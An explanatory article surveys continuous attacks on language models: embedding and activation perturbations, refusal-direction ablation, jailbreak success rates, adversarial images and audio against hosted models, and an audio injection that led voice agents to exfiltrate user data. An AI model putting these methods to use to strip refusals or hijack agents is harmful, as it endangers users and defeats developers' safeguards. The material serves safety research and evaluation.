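# Attacks on the embeddings and activations of open-weight language models

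## Tokens, embeddings, activations and access to a model

An attack on a language model's embeddings or activations alters the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes with, instead of the words it receives. Embedding-space attacks alter the vectors at the model's input, and latent-space attacks alter vectors at its inner layers while it runs. Both are continuous attacks because the attacker chooses real numbers, whereas in a text attack the attacker can choose only words. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can carry out either kind of continuous attack. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through the provider's service.

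Researchers at first paid little attention to continuous attacks. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) explained in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that most work focused on attacks that would transfer to hosted models, whose interfaces usually require text. They thought this was a mistake, because someone with an open-weight model can produce malware or misinformation without using a hosted one. People still disagree about how much continuous attacks matter outside released models, and whether publishing them adds to the risk already created by releasing the weights.

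### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the input has five tokens, and the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one.

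A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the example of "Hello world!", which is split into "Hello", "world" and "!" and becomes 7592, 2088 and 999. The numbering differs between models. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

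The model looks up each token number in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. That row is the token's embedding. In gpt-oss-120b a row holds 2,880 numbers, so a three-token greeting becomes three vectors, or 8,640 numbers. The look-up doesn't depend on context, so "world" yields the same row in every sentence. Text can therefore place only 201,088 different vectors at any one input position, although infinitely many other vectors of 2,880 numbers exist.

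The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b, and each layer adds something to each vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in this way, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same update in compact form:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

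Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token's position after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the embedding. The attention term brings in information from elsewhere in the text. The model computes how much each position up to the current one should count and adds transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions, so the vector at "!" depends on "Hello". The feed-forward term is computed separately at each position. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks, and the model selects four of them for each token.

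The vectors that the layers produce are called activations. Ferrando and colleagues also call them representations. For the greeting, each layer produces 8,640 numbers, and all the layers together produce about 311,000. The model computes new activations for every input.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a second large matrix, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

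$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each layer adds its output to that of the earlier layers, so a change to an embedding or an activation can affect the final probabilities.

### Weights, training and refusal

The weights are all the fixed numbers in this procedure: the embedding table, the matrices inside the layers and the unembedding matrix. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. A smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, runs on machines with 16 GB of memory.

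Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. OpenAI used trillions of tokens for gpt-oss, and the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. At this stage OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things.

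Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, which gives a direction in activation space. They then removed the component of the activations along that direction, an operation known as refusal ablation. Chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests now refused far fewer. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. Refusal ablation teaches a model nothing new, so any knowledge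 in the answers must already have been in the weights.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or an unclear request. A result by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), is more important for separating knowledge from refusal. They found one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusing it. When an attack suppressed the refusal, the model's activations could still mark the request as harmful.

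Suppressing a model's refusals can uncover only what training put into its weights. For this reason, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. How well filtering works is not settled. Casper and colleagues list several cases where it worked against knowledge of biological risks, and one study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss.

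Fine-tuning is additional training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlearning is additional training meant to remove specific knowledge or skills while keeping the model's other abilities intact.

### Three levels of access

Software testers distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied the terms to AI models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers a comparison with cars: an auditor with black-box access can crash-test the car, and an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. For attacks on embeddings and activations the levels are roughly these:

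| Access | What the user can read | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | The model's written answers | The words of the request |
| Hosted service with extra inputs or fine-tuning | Answers and, on some services, the probabilities of output tokens | Words, images or audio; sometimes the output scores; through fine-tuning, the weights, but only indirectly |
| The weights themselves | Weights, embeddings, activations and probabilities | All of these |

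An ordinary chat window gives the lowest level of access to a model. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts.

Services for programmers give somewhat more access. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists text, images, audio and files as possible contents of a user's message. None of the message types carries embeddings or activations. Customers can also request the log-probabilities of the output tokens and add a bias between −100 and 100, applied after the last layer, to the logit of any token they choose, though support varies by model.

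Some providers also sell fine-tuning, in which they train a model on the customer's examples and let the customer query the result but not see its weights. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

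Writers on access disagree about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper, Ezell and colleagues list it under white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and redefining the training objective as white-box. Another distinction in their table matters more for continuous attacks: grey-box access lets an evaluator observe embeddings and activations, but changing them requires white-box access.

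This does not strictly require having the file. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. A provider could offer this access to chosen auditors while its ordinary customers still send only text and media.

Someone who has the weights can read and change everything in the model. Researchers call changes to weights or activations tampering, to distinguish them from changes to the text input. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that any external filters a developer ships with an open-weight model are trivial to disable, and that nobody can monitor the model's use centrally. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. When an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version.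 It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Adversarial examples before and after 2023

Attacks of this kind began with images. As Schwinn and colleagues recount, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2014 that alterations to an input too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the network's error $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible while the change stays below some small size $\varepsilon$:

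$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Pixel brightness is practically continuous. An attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the error, and shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error. A few rounds of this are usually enough.

The method was hard to apply to text because text is discrete. A gradient exists for a sentence's embeddings, but a small step from the embedding of "world" gives a vector that matches no token, so nobody can type it. The attacker has to replace whole tokens, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss, there are about $10^{106}$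 such strings.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that altered images could defeat the safety training of models that accept both pictures and text, while the text attacks available at the time had little success. They conjectured that a better search method for text might succeed. Zou and colleagues found one later that year, and the strings they built using fairly small models also worked on the largest proprietary ones. An embedding-space attack avoids the search over tokens. Schwinn and colleagues observe that it can also drop the limit $\varepsilon$.

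### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack worked under a stated rule. A lenient rule might count any reply that opens with agreement, while a strict one might count only replies containing harmful content that someone could use. Two rates are comparable only if they are based on the same requests and the same rule.

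JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, provides a shared set of 100 harmful instructions. With so few instructions, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, includes an automatic grader that scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1. An average of 0.5 can mean either full compliance with half of the requests or half-useful answers to all of them.

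WMDP-Bio, by Li and colleagues, tests a model's knowledge of hazardous biology rather than its willingness to help. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25. Che and colleagues used it to check eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The model scored 0.70 before unlearning and between 0.24 and 0.32 afterward, depending on the method. A low score can also result from general damage to the model. One of the eight methods lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 0.25, but it also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers, from 0.78 to 0.13.

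## Why attacks on embeddings and activations need the weights

The case for treating continuous attacks as a problem of open-weight models rests on who can alter a model's vectors. Schwinn and colleagues set out the core of it in October 2023, and it comes down to three premises:

- Hosted services usually accept only text, so their customers cannot send vectors of their own.
- Different models have different embedding spaces, so a perturbation (a change to the vectors) that someone computes on one model does not carry over directly to another.
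- Someone who holds a model's weights faces neither obstacle, since they can compute the perturbation on that model and feed it in themselves.

Together these imply that an attacker needs the weights of the very model they want to attack.

### How far the premises hold

Customers who can send only text to a hosted model cannot set its input vectors directly, because every input vector comes from the embedding table. The provider's software imposes this limit, and a provider can build software that accepts other inputs. Fort (2023) pointed out that models that take images, and some systems that retrieve documents, insert the additional material as activations instead of tokens.

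Embedding spaces differ between models partly in size. An embedding has 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-120b and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, so a perturbation made for one can't be added to the other. Equal sizes wouldn't help much, because nothing in training makes two models arrange these numbers in the same way. Suppose someone shuffles the 4,096 numbers in every embedding of a model in the same way and rearranges the rest of the weights to match. The new model gives the same output as the old one for every text, but a perturbation made for the old model now adds its numbers in the wrong places.

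Text attacks can be used without the target model's weights, because anyone can type the same string into any model. The strings that Zou and colleagues developed on Llama 2 in 2023 succeeded against the hosted model GPT-4 in 47% of cases, according to a summary of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

Schwinn and colleagues wrote only that perturbations cannot transfer "directly", which leaves room for transfer between closely related models. Fine-tuned versions of one model start from the same embedding table, and a little extra training may barely change it, so a perturbation made for one version might well work on another. A text-only service would still not accept the perturbation. The limit on transfer matters most when a service does accept vectors from outside, because an attacker without the weights then has no gradient to follow and cannot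 simply use one from another model.

Anyone who holds the weights can, almost by definition, skip the embedding look-up and supply whatever numbers they like, because the look-up runs on their own computer. How they obtained the weights makes no difference, so Che and colleagues include leaked models among those at risk of tampering. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, a longer study that followed the 2023 paper, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) note that many malicious uses of open models require only consumer hardware.

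### Why vectors can do whatever text can do

In general form, the attacker chooses a change from some allowed set so as to make an unwanted outcome as likely or as severe as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; J\big(F(e + \delta)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the embeddings of the input, $\delta$ is the change, $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and $F$ is the model. $J$ is higher the closer the output is to what the attacker wants. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, for instance, $J$ rises with the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help. (The attacker in that study appends extra vectors to the request without changing the request itself, so the notation differs slightly.) In a latent-space attack, the attacker splits the model into an early part and a late part and adds $\delta$ to the activations that pass between them.

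Text attacks and embedding-space attacks differ only in $\Delta$. A text attacker can reach only those inputs in which every vector is a row of the embedding table. For $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ these form a finite set of points inside the continuous space of all arrays of $n$ vectors with $d$ numbers each. The highest value over the whole space cannot be lower than the highest value over some points in it:

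$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{V}^n} J\big(F(E(s))\big) \;\le\; \sup_{v \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} J\big(F(v)\big)$$

where $E(s)$ is the array of embeddings for the string $s$. The worst case over vectors is therefore at least as bad as the worst case over strings of the same length.

Similarly, at the inner layers, every text produces some state of the activations, but many states correspond to no text. This is because the mapping from one layer to the next does not usually reach every possible state, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) observe in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. However, changing a word early in a text also alters the activations at all later positions, so an attacker at an inner layer can reproduce every effect of text only if they control all of those positions, including the ones the model has yet to generate.

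A model that resists every attack in the larger set also resists every attack in the smaller one, so if no array of 20 vectors can make it misbehave, no string of 20 tokens can. This is why Casper, Schulze and colleagues trained models against changed activations, even though they state that they were not concerned with attackers who have access to those activations. They wanted to protect models against inputs that nobody had thought of yet, and they describe the search over activations as a relaxation of the search for such inputs.

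A model that breaks when given an array of vectors may still be safe against all text, because those vectors may lie far from every token. A successful embedding-space attack on an open-weight model therefore does not prove that a customer could do the same to a hosted copy by typing. Measurements are needed to tell whether models weak to one kind of attack tend to be weak to the other. Che and colleagues found that the two weaknesses tended to occur together across 65 model versions that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. They found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation among the nine models they tested for refusal, but nine is too few to settle the question.

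Resistance also means that no successful attack exists, but an experiment can only show that one particular search found none. For example, Che and colleagues attacked the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any unlearning, and their best text attack raised its score on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology, from 0.70 to 0.75. Their best tampering attack reached only 0.71. The gap is small, but it shows that the result of a tampering attack is not necessarily an upper limit on what text attacks can achieve. This may be partly because Che and colleagues limited the size of their changes to embeddings and activations. Such a limit restricts the attack to a small region around the original vectors, which may contain no other token, so the inequality above no longer applies.

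### The sizes involved

Take the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers in each embedding. For 20 tokens there are

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

possible strings. An attacker who controls 20 vectors has $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ real values to adjust. If the computer stores each value in 16 bits, specifying the vectors takes about 1.3 million bits, and specifying the string takes about 300.

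The bigger space is usually easier to search, because a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient of $J$ along all 81,920 values at once. The gradient is a poor guide for choosing tokens, because the nearest alternative token may be too far away for the gradient to predict the effect of substituting it. A search program therefore has to score many substitutions.

Searching a continuous space can take much less computation than searching over text. In 2023 Schwinn and colleagues needed an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes to make Llama-2-7B-chat begin its reply as they wanted, and they succeeded on every request in their test set. Che and colleagues, who wanted one attack to work for many requests, used 600 forward and 600 backward passes to change embeddings. They used between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and a few dozen backward passes for GCG, the text attack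 by Zou and colleagues. But some text attacks are efficient too. BEAST, which uses the model's own token probabilities instead of gradients, took only 630 forward passes.

### Why the attacker needs no size limit

Attacks on images keep the bound $\varepsilon$ small so that the changes don't alarm a person who looks at the picture. A picture of a cat must also still show a cat after the attack for the label "dog" to be a mistake.

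Neither reason applies to someone running a language model alone on their own computer. They have nobody to hide the change from, and they wrote the request and know what they want back, so there is no correct label to preserve. *Soft Prompt Threats* sets no limit on the change because it studies the worst output the model can produce.

An attacker may still choose to keep changes small for practical reasons. Vectors far from anything in training can disrupt the model, and in some of Schwinn and colleagues' 2023 experiments the reply broke down into repetitions of one phrase. Casper, Schulze and colleagues bounded their perturbations and also kept the altered activations within the range of the unaltered ones, to avoid pushing the model into irrelevant states. Such bounds can help a search or a training run, but nothing forces a real attacker to keep to them. A developer who tests an open-weight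 model only against small changes is therefore testing it against weaker attacks than it may face.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Filters, logs and rate limits run on the provider's computers, so they don't apply to someone who runs the weights at home. Rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can send, are an obstacle to an attack that needs thousands of attempts, but an attacker at home is limited only by the speed of their hardware. A company that serves an open-weight model to its own customers can add all of these protections back, but they cover only its own service, and anyone can avoid them by downloading the weights.

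The provider of a hosted model can patch it for every customer at once by replacing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but people who have the old file can keep using it. Hosting sites can remove the old file, which slows its spread but doesn't affect existing copies.

A released model stays exposed to every attack invented later, so its developer must find its weaknesses before release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's adversarial testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include tampering, according to the company's published accounts.

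Attacks that use ordinary text cause the same losses as continuous attacks. A person who types into a downloaded model also avoids the filter, the logs and the rate limit, and can keep using a flawed version after the developer has fixed it. Release cannot be undone, which is a reason to worry about open-weight models under any method of attack.

### Forced answers

Continuous attacks are powerful because the attacker can freely adjust the model's embeddings or activations, but this also makes their results harder to interpret. With enough freedom, an attacker can make the model produce a text that the attacker supplied, and this output doesn't show what the model learned in training.

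*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025; preprint 2023) measured how much text an attacker can dictate in this way. Fort took a passage of random tokens, chose a second random sequence as the target, and searched for a change to the embeddings of the passage's first few tokens that would make the model continue the passage with exactly that target. In Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight research model with 1.4 billion weights, changing the embedding of a single token could dictate about 119 tokens, the length at which his success rate fell to 50%. Changing eight embeddings could dictate about 910.

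The length grows in proportion to the number of embeddings that the attacker controls, and it shrinks when the same change has to work on several passages at once:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa\, a}{n}$$

$t_{\max}$ is the number of tokens the attacker can dictate for each passage, $a$ is the number of embeddings they alter, $n$ is the number of passages, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the model, about 119 here.

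Fort explains the rule by counting bits. An embedding in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 119 tokens take about 1,860. The attacker therefore uses roughly 18 bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across five Pythia models of very different sizes. It was 49 for Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, so it varies with how a model was trained. Fort's largest model had 2.8 billion weights, and the constants may be different for much larger ones.

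Because the targets were random, the models could not have learned them, so all the information in the output came from the attacker's vectors. In another demonstration, Fort altered only the embedding of the word "A" at the start of a simple sum, and the model output 40 tokens of a poem instead of the answer.

Text can force an output too, since anyone can ask a model to repeat a sentence, but an adversarial string has much less room for hidden content. In Pythia-70M, the smallest of the Pythia models he tested, Fort needed about eight chosen input tokens to force one output token, whereas one altered embedding forced about 24. The embedding forced more output because it holds many more bits than a token. Tokens were more efficient per bit, needing about 8 input bits for each output bit against 22 for embeddings, which makes sense for a model trained on tokens.

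Searching for perturbations can invalidate a test of hidden knowledge. Suppose an evaluator asks a model multiple-choice questions about biology and, for each question, searches for a perturbation that makes the correct letter more probable. The model could get a perfect score without knowing any biology, because the perturbations would supply the answers.

Researchers use universal perturbations to rule out the possibility that the perturbation itself supplies the answer. The same change must work for many requests, so it can carry less information about each. In Fort's experiments on Pythia-1.4B, the length of text that one altered embedding could dictate fell from 124 tokens for one passage to 71 for two, 34 for four and 17 for eight. Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal, including the text attacks, citing Fort's work as the reason. When they adapted BEAST to multiple-choice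 questions, they also placed the adversarial tokens before the answer options to keep the options from leaking into the string.

A single perturbation shared across many questions can still encode their answers. Che and colleagues fitted their embedding and latent-space attacks on 64 biology questions. If Fort's rule held for a larger model and for 64 requests, well beyond the eight he tried, one altered embedding could control nearly two tokens per question, and a multiple-choice answer needs only one. Scoring the attack on questions not used in the search prevents this, because a perturbation that is already complete cannot contain the answers to new questions. It might make the model more likely to answer at all, or to favour one letter, but favouring a letter scores no better than guessing when the correct letters are evenly spread.

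*Soft Prompt Threats* reports such a test on a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. This version answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues optimized perturbations to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative opening that did not give away the answer. A universal perturbation fitted on a quarter of the questions brought the score on the rest to 28.6%. Forcing cannot easily explain this, so much of the supposedly deleted knowledge must still have been in the weights.

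The size of the effect is less certain because the scoring counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared in any of several replies. Under the same rule, sampling 100 replies to each question without any perturbation scored 27.8%, so some of the improvement may come from the repeated attempts.

The same experiment suggests that extra freedom can even make an attack less effective. Universal attacks, which use a single perturbation for every question, got more answers right than attacks tailored to each question in all six comparisons, although tailoring should do at least as well. Raising the number of altered vectors from one to 20 also lowered the scores. The differences are a few questions out of 55. Schwinn and colleagues attribute them to overfitting, in which the freer attack gets very good at producing the required opening but makes the text after it worse.

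Attacks on refusal raise a related difficulty, because their target is usually an agreeable first sentence chosen by the attacker. The 100% success rate that Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2023 measures how often the model produced that sentence. Only the text after it comes from the model, which tends to keep complying once it has begun. The 2024 study did not check whether this method leads the model to invent more of its content, and its authors note that researchers in the field generally do not check whether harmful answers are correct.

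### From possible to decisive

The premises support the claim that nobody outside the provider can carry out a continuous attack on a service that takes only text. Calling these attacks decisive for released models is a much stronger claim. It requires that the attacks work on the models people download, and that the replies contain something useful that the attacker did not supply. The set-inclusion argument guarantees neither, since it compares the worst cases of two kinds of attack without showing how bad either of them is.

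Someone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune them or ablate the refusal direction, while a customer who can only send text can do neither. Embedding-space and latent-space attacks therefore make a released model more dangerous only if they give its holder something these other methods do not, or achieve the same result with fewer resources.

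## Hosted models that accept more than text

The argument that continuous attacks need the weights depends on the service accepting only text. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023 that attacks through images or audio expose a language model to the weaknesses of continuous inputs. The large providers now sell models that accept images and audio. Customers can send these models numbers that are converted into vectors, so the text-only premise fails for these services. The premise about transfer may still hold, since a customer must compute the attack on some other model.

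### How a picture becomes vectors

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used images to attack open models that accept both images and text. In these models, a separate network called a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and another component converts those into vectors the same size as token embeddings. The language model processes them together with the embeddings of the written request. The image vectors need not match any row of the embedding table.

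An attacker can adjust 150,528 brightness values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. But the attacker can produce only vectors that the encoder can make from an image, and changing the image does not change the embeddings of the written request. Image input therefore gives partial continuous access.

Carlini and colleagues made every multimodal model they tried produce a chosen toxic phrase in every test. The text attacks of the time, which could change up to 30 tokens, succeeded in at most 8% of tests on Vicuna, a text model with safety training. The success rule was lenient, as it counted any reply that contained the chosen word. In one text test, for example, Vicuna's reply contained a swear word followed by an explanation that it was a joke.

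The study tested its attacks only on models whose weights were available. The public could not yet send images to GPT-4 or Gemini, so the study did not determine whether a customer could attack a hosted model in the same way.

### Images that defeat refusals

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of transfer, found very little of it across more than 40 open models. An image made for one model always got past that model's refusals, and the same image worked for many different requests. It had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the one attacked. Making one image for eight models was about as easy as making it for one, and the image worked on all eight, but it failed on every model outside the group.

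Schaeffer and colleagues found that transfer improved between close relatives, models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data. An image made for one such model raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images made for eight close relatives of a target came near the maximum score on most targets, but none worked on a relative whose training had one extra stage. The study included no hosted models, and Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they did not claim such attacks were impossible.

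These results suggest that a hosted model is at greater risk if it is a lightly retrained version of an open-weight model, because an outsider may be able to attack it with images computed on the original. If the company trained its model from scratch, it has published no closely related model for the outsider to use.

Later attempts on open models had mixed results. *FORCE* (2025) reports success rates of 64% to 92% on three older models, but only 11% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Llama 3.2. The high rates may partly reflect the older models' weak refusals. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of one of the older models, LLaVA-v1.6, complied with 80% of the requests in one test set without any attack.

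Cui and colleagues also tried hosted models. They made a single image on one open model with 7 billion weights and sent it with harmful requests to three small commercial models:

| Hosted model | Success without the attack | Success with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6% | 16% |
| Average | 20% | 32% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests per model, so chance could explain the difference on any one model. The average is somewhat more reliable. The attack also changes the wording of the request, and the hosted models were not tested with the new wording alone. On open models, the new wording alone raised the average on one test set from about 6% to 25%, almost entirely because of LLaVA-v1.6, and adding the image raised it to 58%. The image probably contributed on the hosted models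 too, but the table does not show how much. Two older image attacks did worse on the hosted models than no attack, averaging 11% and 15%.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 17.0% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, using images made on an open Qwen model. Rates varied widely between sets of harmful requests. On Gemini, the rate was 58.7% on one set and 11.4% on another. None of the six hosted models in these two studies was its provider's leading model in 2026, so the results do not show how often the attacks succeed on current flagships.

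A provider whose hosted model accepts images can still use its filters and close accounts. This already affects research. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of their test of commercial models, partly to reduce the chance that providers would blacklist them.

An attacker may not need a continuous search to exploit image input either, because a picture can contain written words. FigStep, which works this way and uses no gradients, had an average success rate of 67% on five open models in tests by Cui and colleagues, close to the 71% for their own optimized image. FigStep is less convenient because it needs a new picture for every request.

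### Images that change the description

Images transfer far better when the attacker only wants the model to misdescribe them. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, slightly altered one picture so that a model would describe a different, chosen picture instead. They computed the changes on five open models and tested the altered pictures on hosted models. GPT-4o rated how similar each description was to that hosted model's description of the chosen picture, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

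In August 2026 the altered pictures succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average across five recent hosted models, each tested on 1,000 pairs of pictures. The success rate was between 56% and 61% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8 (82%), but slightly more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar rates with another method, 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

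These figures are weak evidence about harmful compliance, because a model that describes a dog as a boat has made a mistake but has not answered anything it should have refused. The difference in transfer makes sense if separately trained vision encoders represent the content of pictures in similar ways. An alteration that makes several open encoders treat one picture as another can then mislead an encoder the attacker has not seen. To defeat a refusal, the vectors also have to change what the language model does with a request, which may depend much more on the particular model.

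Misdescription mainly endangers the service's honest users. For example, a seller could alter a product photograph so that a shopping assistant describes a different product. The user sees a normal photograph and has no reason to suspect the answer.

Providers can process every incoming picture before the model reads it. Jia and colleagues tested six such treatments, including compression and smoothing, on six hosted models, using a smaller sample of 100 pairs per model. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without treatment and between 58.7% and 80.3% of the time with it, depending on the method. A provider can add such a step without retraining the model, but even the most effective treatment tested removed less than a third of the successes.

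### Sound

Sound waves are also continuous, but not every audio model gives its language model continuous inputs. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, some models convert features of the sound directly into vectors. Others first convert the sound into audio tokens, which have their own rows in an enlarged embedding table. In these models, the attacker can vary the sound freely but can reach only a finite set of embeddings. Some models combine both methods.

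Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open audio models of all these kinds. Their attacker is a third party who can alter a recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. The altered recordings sounded like ordinary speech or music with some reverberation. They produced the attacker's chosen behaviour in 79% to 96% of cases on average, depending on the behaviour, even with user instructions not used in the search.

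The attack requires the model's weights, but it worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure because providers often release the weights of their audio models or of close variants. The agents took actions the user had not authorised, including running sensitive web searches, downloading malicious files and emailing out the user's information. Both premises of the access argument fail here, because the service accepts a continuous input and the attacker can compute the attack on the same model or a close relative. Chen and colleagues informed both companies, which, unlike the developer of a downloaded model, could still change the models or restrict what the agents can do.

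There is less evidence about attacks on hosted audio models without an open relative. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes one case in which an altered recording made OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio ignore a user's harmless question and give the attacker's chosen response. One case is not enough to estimate a success rate. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that adding persuasive wording and a suitable manner of speaking made an existing audio attack more successful on both. It concludes that these features transfer better than direct changes to the sound wave. If so, an attacker on these services gains more from choosing the words and how they are spoken than from being able to edit the sound wave.

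### Services that accept vectors or steer activations

Many providers sell an "embeddings" service that converts a customer's text into vectors, which are useful for search. The service does not let customers send vectors to a chat model.

vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to serve models, has an option that lets users send embeddings in place of text. The option is off by default, and the documentation advises operators to turn it on only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the server. In November 2025 vLLM's developers disclosed a vulnerability, CVE-2025-62164, through which a request with malformed embeddings could crash the server and possibly run the sender's code on it. The flaw was unrelated to refusals, but it gave operators another reason to accept embeddings only from trusted users.

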